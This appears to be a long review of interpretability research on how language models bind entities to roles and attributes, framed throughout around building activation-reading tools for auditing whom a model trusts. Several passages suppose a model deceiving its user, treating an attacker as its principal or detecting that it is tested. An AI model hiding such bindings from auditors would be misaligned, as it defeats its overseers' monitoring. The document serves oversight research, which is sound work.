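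With more varied sentences, including passives and relative clauses, the decoder reconstructed sentences better from the equation's vectors than from the model's own. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reproduced 96 percent of sentences word for word from the equation's vectors and 71 percent from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows a role-filler structure imperfectly and that the equation provides a cleaner version of it. That is plausible, since the decoder was trained only on the model's own vectors, but an auditor has to read those noisier vectors.

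Roles based on a word's position in the sentence, counted from both ends, fitted much better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers retrained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis. The activation at the full stop seems to encode mainly word order, which an auditor can already see in the transcript. Grammatical roles would be more useful to an auditor, who would otherwise still have to work out who acted on whom in a passive sentence.

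### Replacing the input inside GPT-OSS

Because the decoder was new, these results show that the information is present but not that the language model uses it. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to solve short sums, draw conclusions from syllogisms, predict the output of Python functions, and rewrite English sentences in three ways, such as from active to passive. For each problem, they replaced the vectors at every token that could vary, in all 25 layers, and let GPT-OSS produce its answer from the replacements.

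The most successful equations expressed each token's vector as a sum of bindings for that token and all earlier ones. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "spy" bound to a role that means roughly "the subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". With roles of this kind, average accuracy on every task came within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

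The score counts correct answers, though, not answers that match GPT-OSS's. GPT-OSS gets about a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, and a similar overall score doesn't show that the equation leads to the same mistakes. An auditor would be especially interested in the cases the model gets wrong.

### Editing one binding at a time

If an activation is a sum of bindings, it should be possible to change one and leave the rest alone. To move an adjective with vector f from one role to another, the researchers compute

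h′ = h − W(f ⊗ r_old) + W(f ⊗ r_new)

In their opening example, the researchers move "clever" from the subject to the object, so that the model responds to "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The adjective edits for which they report an accuracy move the adjective from the object to the subject. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS should respond as if the economists were polite. Because each token carries traces of the earlier ones, the researchers made the change at every token and layer where the equation predicted a difference.

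| Edit to GPT-OSS's activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |

The average success rate was 90.3 percent across 31 types of edit, including ones that replaced a word or number. The edits in the table are the most informative about binding because they change only the arrangement of the words or symbols, as in a minimal pair.

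The edits might change only the recorded word order. To test this, the researchers compared "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" with "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In both, "popular" can move from fifth to eighth place to describe the librarian, but the librarian has a different grammatical role in each sentence. If only word order mattered, an edit computed for one sentence would also work on the other. For this pair in the tense-changing task, matching edits (computed for the same sentence) worked essentially every time, while mismatched edits (computed for the other sentence) essentially never did. Across all pairs tested, matching edits worked at least 94 percent of the time, and mismatched edits worked at most 61 percent of the time. The 61 percent case involved relative clauses, so word order probably accounts for some of the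 effect there.

A further test changed only the vector at the edited word. This worked almost as well as the full edit for replacing a word, but much less well for changing its role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to spread information about structure over many positions, so a tool that reads only one position might miss much of it.

### Shared parts or separate concepts

Much interpretability research assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that an activation is a sum of vectors for the concepts present. If the concepts are single words, the sum is a bag of concepts that doesn't record their roles, but if they include concepts such as "cats as subject", it can record bindings too. Unlike in a tensor product, the vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" need not share any structure.

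A good fit can't show which account is right. A tensor product encoder with enough dimensions can learn an unrelated vector for every role-filler pair. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial network that used a separate random vector for each letter-position pair. DISCOVER fitted the network well, although the network had no systematic binding.

Testing the equation on new combinations can distinguish the two accounts. For example, the researchers fitted it to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that did. If the network builds its bindings from shared parts, the vectors for C and for third place should combine correctly. If it doesn't, the equation has no basis for predicting the new binding. With n unfamiliar pairs, it could then do no better than put the leftover letters in the empty places at random, which is right once in n! attempts (once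 in six for three pairs). The equation failed completely on the artificial network. On GPT-OSS, it did much better than this baseline in every task except arithmetic. It also did well on activations at full stops in all seven language models, except in some of the first layers.

This result depended on a penalty during fitting that pushes the encoder to use fewer dimensions. In tuning runs on three of the language models, accuracy on inputs with five unfamiliar pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 percent with it. The penalty can't create regularities that the model lacks, so the result is still evidence for shared parts. But without testing on unfamiliar pairs, a researcher could end up with an equation that fits familiar cases well and fails on new ones.

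The researchers withheld these combinations only from the data used to fit the equation, not from the language models' training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often handle new combinations poorly. In earlier work they cite, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic codes only for combinations it has encountered. This could be a problem for an auditor when a party appears in an unusual role, such as a monitoring system that deceives the model it monitors.

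#### A board game as a test case

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) compares the two accounts in OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The model learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board. But earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the board from its activations, using 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares.

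Lee and colleagues treat the squares as roles and the colours as fillers, with "empty" counting as a colour. Their probe maps an activation to a matrix B and scores each combination of square and colour as rᵀBf, where r is the vector for the square and f the vector for the colour. It reached 99 percent accuracy, the same as the linear probes, with about 58 percent as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85 percent. The researchers could also recover close approximations of the original 192 directions from the new probe, so these seemingly separate directions can be broken down into shared parts.

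It is less clear whether the network itself uses those parts. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and colour, and the probe was again 99 percent accurate. The vectors the probe learned for the squares are better evidence. Distances on the board explained 54 percent of the variance in how similar these vectors were, compared with 24 percent in the control. When the researchers used the probe to edit the board inside the model, the model's predicted moves changed as they should, with almost no errors, but edits based on ordinary linear probes worked about as well. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT natively represents the board as a tensor product.

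A successful test on new combinations supports systematic binding in general, but it doesn't identify which scheme a model uses. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major vector schemes for binding, including Plate's circular convolution, are special cases of the equation they fit.

### From the equation to a reading tool

DISCOVER predicts activations from known bindings, but an auditor needs to infer the bindings from the activations. Zhang and McCoy run the equation in reverse. They subtract b, apply an approximate inverse of W to recover the matrix, unbind the role of interest, and compare the result with the vector for each possible filler. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single linear probe that needs no separate training. On Qwen3-8B, this probe identified the subject 99.7 percent of the time and the object 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent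 on both for probes trained in the usual way. The variance the equation left unexplained evidently did not prevent the probe from reading these two bindings accurately.

In one toy network that reverses sequences, however, the probe derived from the equation identified the first number only 57 percent of the time, and a trained probe did so 59 percent of the time. Yet when the researchers gave the equation's vector to the network's own decoder, the decoder reversed 99.96 percent of the sequences correctly. A network can apparently use a binding that a linear probe can't read reliably.

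The same equation yields a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that describes each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. Zhang and McCoy built one with a feature for each role-filler pair, such as "actor as subject", and it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary sparse autoencoders. A list of features can therefore contain bindings in principle, but these features had clear labels only because the researchers had specified the pairs beforehand.

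Finally, they used equations fitted at each layer to imitate their patch from "actor" to "linguist". Instead of copying an activation, they applied the calculated difference between the two subjects. Across all layers and positions, the effects matched those of ordinary patching almost exactly, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models. This supports the equation but is weaker evidence about binding than the adjective edits, because the patch introduces a new word.

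### The roles an auditor would have to supply

In all three papers, the experimenters chose the roles. McCoy and colleagues used 3,771 roles for the Python task, in which programs had two short functions and two lists. They chose the roles themselves so that they could study how a model represents structure without also having to discover which structure it represents. A 2020 version of the method could find roles automatically, but they expect that extending DISCOVER to the range of text that modern models handle will require more work on finding roles this way.

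Choosing the wrong categories can hide a binding. In OthelloGPT, linear probes work when researchers label pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. A language model might similarly track "whoever I am working for" while an auditor looks for "the user" and "the developer".

A deeper difficulty is that the experimenter assigns the roles from the text. In a template about a spy and a poet, these roles will almost always match the model's understanding, but an auditor needs to find out whether they match. If an attacker has persuaded a model to treat the attacker as its principal, an equation that uses the attacker's true role describes the activations the model should have had. An auditor could calculate the activation with the attacker as principal and again with the attacker as adversary, then see which is closer to the real one. But fitting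 such an equation would require many examples in which the auditor already knew whom the model trusted. None of the three papers includes roles for principals or adversaries.

The intervention and generalisation results are good evidence that GPT-OSS uses systematic bindings in short, regular problems, but they can't show that the equation captures everything the activations represent. If replacing the activations erased a model's representation that it was probably being tested, the model could still turn an active sentence into a passive one, and the substitution accuracy wouldn't change.

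The equation also assumes that the activation already contains the binding when the tool reads it. The model might instead look up the binding only when it needs the answer.

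## Intervention experiments on how models match entities to attributes

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed an account of how such a lookup could work, and most later experiments build on it. They gave LLaMA-30B prompts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city Bob lives in. The model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the prompt connects Bob to Thailand, so the activations must somehow record that pairing.

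On this account, the model marks each entity and its attribute with the same abstract tag, called a *binding ID*. Alice and France share one tag, and Bob and Thailand share another. When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's. The activation at "Thailand" therefore only has to encode the country and the tag, not any information about Bob.

Feng and Steinhardt write the activation at an entity as Γ_E(e, k) and the activation at an attribute as Γ_A(a, k), where e is the entity, a is the attribute and k is the pair's number, counting from zero. If these *binding functions* capture everything that matters for the answer, two predictions follow.

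One prediction, *factorizability*, is that an experimenter can replace a word and keep the pairing. Suppose a second prompt begins with Carol and Italy. Because Italy is the first country in that prompt, its activation should have the same tag as France's in the original prompt. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations like this into the original prompt at every layer and held the activations at later words fixed. The model then answered as if Alice lived in Italy, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. When they copied the activations for both the name and the country, the model paired Carol with Italy, and questions about Alice produced roughly equal probabilities for all the countries.

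The other prediction, *position independence*, is that the model matches tags wherever they are. LLaMA applies position information inside the attention calculation, so an experimenter can change where an activation appears to be without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the activations for France and Thailand until they had swapped places. The model still paired Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, whereas matching by position would have paired Alice with Thailand. Moving a country later made it a somewhat more likely answer whichever person the question was about, so the researchers treat this as a separate bias and correct for it.

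#### Exchanging the tags

The simplest way to combine a word and a tag is to add two vectors:

Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here f stands for the word and b for the tag. Feng and Steinhardt couldn't observe b directly, but they estimated the difference between two tags by subtracting the activation at the first country from the activation at the second and averaging over 500 samples. Adding this difference at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two tags without changing the countries. The table gives the model's accuracy, scored against the original pairing.

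| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97 to 0.98 | 1.00 |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, which would be hard to explain if the edits had simply damaged the model.

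The tags also worked across tasks. In prompts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual tags with ones estimated from other kinds of prompt. Tags from sentences about favourite foods gave 80 percent accuracy and tags from coloured shapes gave 71 percent, compared with 88 percent for the task's own tags and 33 percent for guessing. An auditor might therefore be able to learn a model's tags from harmless examples and then look for them elsewhere.

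However, an auditor can't learn much from a single tag. If a model gave "the customer" and "attacker" the same binding ID, a tool that read only one of these words would find that word and an arbitrary tag. To detect the pairing, it would have to read both positions and compare their tags. Because b_E and b_A are different vectors, it would also have to learn which entity tags go with which attribute tags.

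Models don't always use binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt tested a fine-tuned model, Tulu-13B, on multiple-choice prompts that list options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before the question. When they copied in only the activations at the end of the option text from a prompt with the letters reversed, the model's answers almost completely reversed. The option text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so those activations must also have contained the letter. In this task, the model seems to store the whole binding at the end of the option text.

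### Tags that record the order of mention

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that binding IDs largely reflect the order in which the pairs appear, though in principle they could be any markers that differ from pair to pair. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and asked about one box. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations at that box's name in the question lined up along a single direction in the order the boxes were mentioned.

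They then pushed the activation for Box Z, the first box, along this direction. After one step the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it answered "map". With further steps, it named later objects in the list, although it sometimes repeated or skipped one. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can stop short of the next range or jump over it.

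This finding is compatible with position independence. Feng and Steinhardt moved activations after the model had computed them, when the tags were already in place. Order of mention can determine which tag a pair gets, and the model can then match the tags wherever they are. Order also differs from position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, every box moved to a later position but kept its place in the order. The direction they had found tracked the order and had almost no correlation with the amount of filler.

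Another of their tests is more worrying for an auditor. They rewrote the prompts to mention an apple and Box E without saying that the apple was in the box, and the order signals for the two still matched almost as well as before. So a match may show only that two things hold the same place in their respective sequences. If a transcript named three customers and later described three types of fraud, the signals for the second customer and the second type of fraud might match even if nothing connected them.

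### Three ways to find the answer

These experiments used short lists of at most seven pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used up to twenty groups and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. It covered ten binding tasks and nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten.

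In a short example of their method, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. It then asks what Tim loves, so the answer is "tea". A second prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. It asks what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". The researchers take the activation at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the original prompt. The model's answer to the original prompt then depends on what the copied activation contains.

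| Mechanism | What the copied activation contains | Answer in the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second entry" | jam |
| Lexical | "The entry with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "The word *pie*" | pie |

If the copied activation had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The *positional mechanism* matches the earlier findings about order, and the *lexical mechanism* is what most people would expect, since it searches for the name given in the question. The *reflexive mechanism* is less intuitive. Suppose the question is "Who loves tea?" Attention reaches only backwards, so the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the tea mentioned after it, and the model can't find Tim by searching for a name marked with "tea". But it can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to the word "tea", retrieve the pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to the name.

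A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would produce the same result in this experiment. To tell them apart, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original list. Copying the activation at the usual layer no longer made the model say the second prompt's answer, which would be expected if the activation held a pointer, because the original list had no "cod" to point to. Copying it one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model say "cod".

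In lists of twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in Gemma-2-2B, the model that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied most closely. Many other answers fell near the right position, which suggests that the positional signal had become less precise. The model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first.

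The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each entry i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

i_P, i_L and i_R are the positions of the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ is greater when i_P is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the entry's position.

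The formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to Gemma-2-2B's, where 1 means identical. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report this as "95% agreement", but it is not the share of answers the formula predicts correctly. A version that used only position and put all its weight on one entry scored 0.44, worse than treating every entry as equally likely.

These tests deliberately make the signals disagree. In an ordinary prompt, the signals should all point to the same entry, and when the researchers aligned the positional signal with one of the others, the model consistently gave the answer both indicated. An auditor's tool that read only the positional signal could perform very well on two-party conversations but name the wrong party in the middle of a long transcript, even though the model found the right one by name.

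Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups also weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional signal for every group in the first half of the list except the first. Agents often work with transcripts at least this long.

Models also differ in how many bindings they can recall. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of pairs and asked about one of them. Across 29 open models with up to 12 billion parameters, accuracy fell halfway to chance at anywhere from 3 pairs to 24, the most their test could measure. The median was 3 pairs for models with older training recipes and 16 for newer ones. Today's leading models are far larger, but if a model of any size has lost a binding, an auditor may have no correct binding to read.

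The mechanism can also depend on training. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text relied mainly on position, whereas models also trained on images matched by content, even when tested on text. An auditor would therefore have to check which mechanism a model uses before trusting a tool developed on another model. The auditor could check the attention calculation, for example. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the order signal from the lexical signal in the queries and keys of attention heads, and edits each signal to test its effect.

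### Cells for entities and relations

In a real transcript, a party usually has several attributes, so a tag for the party isn't enough to pick out a single attribute. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied passages such as one where Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. They numbered the entities and relations in the order the passage introduced them. Jose is entity 2 and current home is relation 2, so Berlin belongs in cell [2, 2].

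The researchers fitted a regression that predicts both numbers from the activation at each attribute. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct, two to five directions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two most informative directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

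To test whether the model uses the grid, the researchers moved the activation at an attribute such as "Berlin" to different points on the grid. The model's score for Berlin as the answer was highest when the activation lay in Berlin's own cell and declined smoothly as it moved away. Disturbing the activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect. Changing the relation number in the question also made the model favour the answer from the next relation.

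The grid reflects more than the order of attributes in a rigid template, where every person's birthplace comes first and home second. Dai and colleagues tested this by removing some of the second and third people's attributes, or shuffling their order, while leaving the first person's description unchanged. A regression fitted to the altered passages still explained about 80 percent of the variance in the numbers for the original passages, and vice versa. The fit was about 95 percent across 13 other patterns, including ones where different people had different sets of relations. Relations with similar meanings also had similar coordinates.

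Cells could keep several events apart. If an attacker deceives the model and the model then deceives the user, there would be one cell for "whom the attacker deceived" and another for "whom the model deceived". But the model would be an attribute in the first cell and an entity in the second, and Dai and colleagues say they haven't investigated how a language model assigns numbers when something changes from one to the other.

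The regression read bindings well on a test designed to expose stereotypes. In one passage, the CEO lives in Canada and the person living in Canada is female. From the activation at "female", the regression identified the right person 94 percent of the time when the facts went against the stereotype and 95 percent when they fitted it, better than the average reported for propositional probes, an earlier decoder of bindings. But a regression fitted to one subject, such as cities, often did worse on another. Shifting the activations by a constant vector for each cell improved the results, but calculating that vector requires examples from the new subject with known bindings, and an auditor would have few such examples of a model treating someone as an adversary.

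### Beliefs, programs and changing facts

Recognising deception also requires keeping track of who believes what. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories such as one in which Bob fills an opaque container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Carla believes that her container holds coffee, while Bob doesn't know what is in it. The researchers worked out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about these beliefs, using examples that the model gets right.

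They found a recurring pattern they call a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of a reference. One, the *address*, sits beside information that may be useful later, called the *payload*. The other, the *pointer*, goes to a later token. When the model needs the information, attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to that later token.

In the story about drinks, the activation at "coffee" collects tags for Carla, the container and the drink, each based on order of mention. The model answers a question about Carla's belief with two lookbacks. It first uses the tags for Carla and the container to find the drink's tag, and then uses that tag to find the word "coffee".

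An unusual patching result supports this account. The researchers wrote a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that Carla came first and had tea. They then copied the activation at the last token of this prompt into the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as expected if the activation contained the answer by then. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activation in those layers apparently encoded "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. A tool that looked for drink names in those layers would probably have missed the answer, even though the model had already selected it.

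The researchers also added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other. If the sentence is changed to say that Bob can see Carla, the answer about Bob's belief should change from "unknown" to "coffee". Patching the sentence changed the answer this way in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither patch worked alone but the two together did, presumably because the model needed a matching pointer and address. An experimenter who patched one place at a time could have concluded that these layers didn't contain the information.

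Prakash and colleagues hope such work will help reveal deception that doesn't show in a model's outputs. That is plausible, but Bob and Carla are characters in a story, and a model might track its own user's beliefs differently.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) traces how a lookup develops during training. The researchers trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters on 17-line programs that end with a query for a variable's value. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, along with irrelevant assignments, and end with a query for z. The model has to follow the chain from z back to 8.

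Early in training, the model learned only that the answer was a number, and its accuracy was about 12 percent. It then began to pick numbers from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56 percent because long chains often start there. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9 percent. Patching showed the value passing from one assignment in the chain to the next through successive layers. The researchers also found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between programs had the intended effect 92 percent of the time for numbers and 87 percent for names.

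The trained model kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model usually sent it straight to the end of the program in the first layers, without following the chain. A tool built to monitor the chain could therefore miss how the model reached many of its correct answers. If larger models also keep their shortcuts, a model might usually determine whom to obey from the content of a conversation, but sometimes obey whoever spoke first.

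Wu and colleagues also found signs that the model tracked only the variable values it needed to answer the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that language models similarly tend to gather the relevant context when a question arrives instead of updating a full record as the facts change. If a party's standing changes partway through a conversation, for instance because an apparent colleague turns out to be an impostor, the model might not revise anything until it next has to decide whether to follow that party's instructions. A tool that took a reading before then could find the old binding.

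### Lookups and single vectors

The tensor product equations that McCoy and colleagues fitted seem to describe something quite different, since they add up all the bindings in one vector. The difference is partly because the researchers examined different tokens. Zhang and McCoy fitted their sentence equations at the full stop, while the lookup experiments mostly changed activations at names, attributes and questions. A model could summarise a sentence at the full stop and also keep tags at the individual words.

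The replacement experiment on GPT-OSS doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because the model's attention heads could still perform a lookup on the replaced activations. Some of the roles McCoy and colleagues used also resemble the addresses Prakash and colleagues describe, because they record an earlier word at the position of a later one.

Binding IDs can also be written as a tensor product, by treating "France" as the filler of a "content" role and the binding ID as the filler of a "tag" role, then adding the two products. A good fit to a tensor product equation therefore doesn't rule out binding IDs. The disagreement is over whether the model multiplies the attribute by something that identifies its entity or just adds a tag.

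These possibilities make different predictions about edits. Suppose the model multiplies, and r₀ and r₁ are the role vectors for the first and second pair. Moving a country with vector f from the first pair to the second changes the activation by

W(f ⊗ r₁) − W(f ⊗ r₀) = W(f ⊗ (r₁ − r₀))

This change depends on f, so France and Thailand would need different edits. With binding IDs, the change is b_A(1) − b_A(0) for every country. Feng and Steinhardt applied one average edit to all the countries and reversed nearly every answer. This result favours added tags, at least for LLaMA-30B in this task. A product code could give the same result if the country vectors shared a large component, but that component would then function as a tag.

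Estimating tags by averaging can also miss binding information. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) examines how models respond when the contents of two boxes are swapped, and estimates tags in a similar way. The paper warns that averaging could understate the mechanism if binding information is nonlinear, occupies several subspaces or changes from layer to layer. If an auditor removed the average tags and the model's behaviour didn't change, the model might still have a record of the binding.

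The accounts imply different places for an auditor to look. If the full stop contains a usable summary, the auditor can recover the filler of each role from the activation there. If the model relies on tags, the auditor has to compare activations at several words. The activation at a party's first mention can then contain a tag but nothing that the text says later, so the words that state later facts about the party, and later mentions of it, are more promising places to look for those facts.

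If the model gathers the information only when needed, the best place to look is the token where it is about to act, in a layer after the lookup. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reading slightly too early would give "the first drink" instead of "beer". An auditor could turn such a reference into a name by counting through the transcript, but would have to know what the model had counted, which is easy with a list of seven boxes and much harder with a long email thread.

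One could also trigger the lookup by adding a question, such as "Who is deceiving whom?" This would show what the model can retrieve when asked, but not whether it had retrieved the same information earlier, when it decided to follow an instruction.

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt contains a word for the attribute, such as "France", "coffee" or "female". Prompts usually contain no such word for standing. A model may infer that a user is an adversary without anyone having written "adversary" or anything like it, so an auditor may have no word whose tag they could compare with the user's.

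## Who did what to whom, and bindings a model encodes but does not use

Semantic roles usually have no word of their own either. In "the lawyer saved the author", no word marks the lawyer as the agent, so a model has to work out from the grammar who did the saving. If auditors could find where a model does this, they might be able to read who did what to whom.

### Circuits for semantic roles

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) traces the components that help a model choose a word for a given role. It uses pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The courier delivered the package to the" and "The courier delivered the package with the". The first calls for a goal, such as "office", and the second for an instrument, such as "truck". The study covers eight roles, including location, time and beneficiary (the person for whom someone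 does something), in a small LLaMA model and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training.

The researchers estimated how much the signal along each connection between two components affected the model's confidence in the right word. The 200 highest-scoring connections formed the role's *circuit*. By the end of training, no more than 28 attention heads and MLPs accounted for 89 to 92 percent of the total score, but the circuits for the four roles they describe most fully had only 31 to 36 components by then.

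The circuits emerged gradually during training. Their structure changed smoothly, but each circuit's ability to reproduce the model's performance in isolation rose and fell. The beneficiary circuit had the most complex structure but never met the researchers' criterion for being necessary to the task. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be present without the model using it.

Different sizes of Pythia shared 24 to 42 percent of their most important components, and the largest Pythia shared 51 percent with the LLaMA model. The overlap in connections was only 11 to 17 percent. An auditor who had mapped a circuit in one model would therefore have some idea which components to check in another, but would have to trace the connections again.

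These experiments don't test whether a model can tell an agent from a patient. The sentences in each pair have different prepositions, so a model could choose "office" because places often follow "to the". Changing the wording within a role made little difference for location and instrument, which suggests the circuits don't depend on one memorised phrase. But telling a deceiver from a victim is harder, because the same two words appear in both sentences with their roles swapped.

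### When agent and patient trade places

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested such reversals with 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author". They compared each sentence with a passive version that kept the meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version that kept the grammar ("the author saved the lawyer"), using one vector per sentence from each of four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. In all four, the original's vector was more similar to the reversed sentence's vector than to the passive sentence's. People who rated the similarity of such pairs judged the passive sentence to be closer to the original.

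This result could mislead an auditor who searched a model's activations for cases resembling "the model deceived the user". The search might rank "the user deceived the model" above "the user was deceived by the model", which has the right meaning. The result also fits McCoy and colleagues' finding that the activation at the full stop mainly encodes word order.

The roles could still be present in a small part of the vector. To check, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve constructions, such as "It was the man who gave the woman the milk". They trained a linear classifier to judge whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient, then tested it on constructions they had left out of its training. Its accuracy was mostly below 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the best layer, a GPT-2 layer, accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending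 on which constructions they had left out.

These scores are only weak evidence that the information is missing. Judging whether two sentences match resembles the "exclusive or" problem, so a linear classifier can struggle with it even when each sentence's roles are easy to read. Zhang and McCoy's probes identified the subject and object almost perfectly at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, but this was in simple active sentences, where the subject is also the agent. Denning and colleagues' models are also old and were trained only to predict words.

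The same kind of classifier did better with attention, reaching 79 percent accuracy from the weights of a single head in BERT, a model in which each word can attend to words both before and after it. In most constructions, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient. A tool that reads only the vector at the end of a sentence could miss roles that show up in how a model moves information between words. But Denning and colleagues didn't change the head's behaviour, so their result doesn't show that BERT relies on it.

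Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, did intervene, in models with only 0.4 to 57 million transformer parameters. They first tested how much the models had learned about roles from predicting text by freezing the transformer layers and training a simple readout and the word vectors to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" The answers scored 36 to 45 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 24 to 26 when the frozen layers were untrained. Training the whole model on the task raised the score to between 45 and 66.

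Griffiths and Musolesi then disabled neurons that responded selectively to agents. This harmed performance in the small models, but in the larger ones these neurons seemed to interfere with the task. Neurons that respond to agents can therefore seem suitable for reading the role even when the model can answer without them.

### Two characters at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey studied this gap between encoding and use in Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters in four sentences each. Each description implies one of 15 traits, such as brave or ambitious. For example, one character collects smooth stones and watches raindrops run down windows, which presumably suggests "calm". The model therefore has to infer the trait, as it would often have to infer a party's standing.

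The researchers recorded the activation at the end of each sentence, in layer 45 of the model's 64. They wanted to know whether an activation in Bob's description also contained Alice's trait. An ordinary probe has one direction for each trait, but "this character is calm" may have a different direction from "the previous character was calm". Their *multi-slot probe* therefore has several sets of directions, called *slots*, and learns which ones to use for each character at each point in the text. For an activation h, its prediction for character e is

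p_e = softmax(α_e1 W₁ᵀh + α_e2 W₂ᵀh + …)

Each W is a linear classifier for all 15 traits. The weights α also depend on h and add up to one. The researchers chose the number of slots, and training determined what each one was for.

With one slot, the probe identified 30 percent of traits correctly across all characters and positions, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. A second slot raised this to 47 percent, and four slots to 56 percent. The averages are low because they include characters described much earlier. The probe was nearly perfect for the character being described and still strong for the previous one, but its accuracy fell sharply for earlier characters, except the first in the list. Separate probes for each character and position showed the same pattern, so it probably isn't an artefact of the multi-slot design.

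One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The correlation between their weights was only 0.11, so the two slots read nearly unrelated directions. Two traits with similar directions in one slot also didn't necessarily have similar directions in the other.

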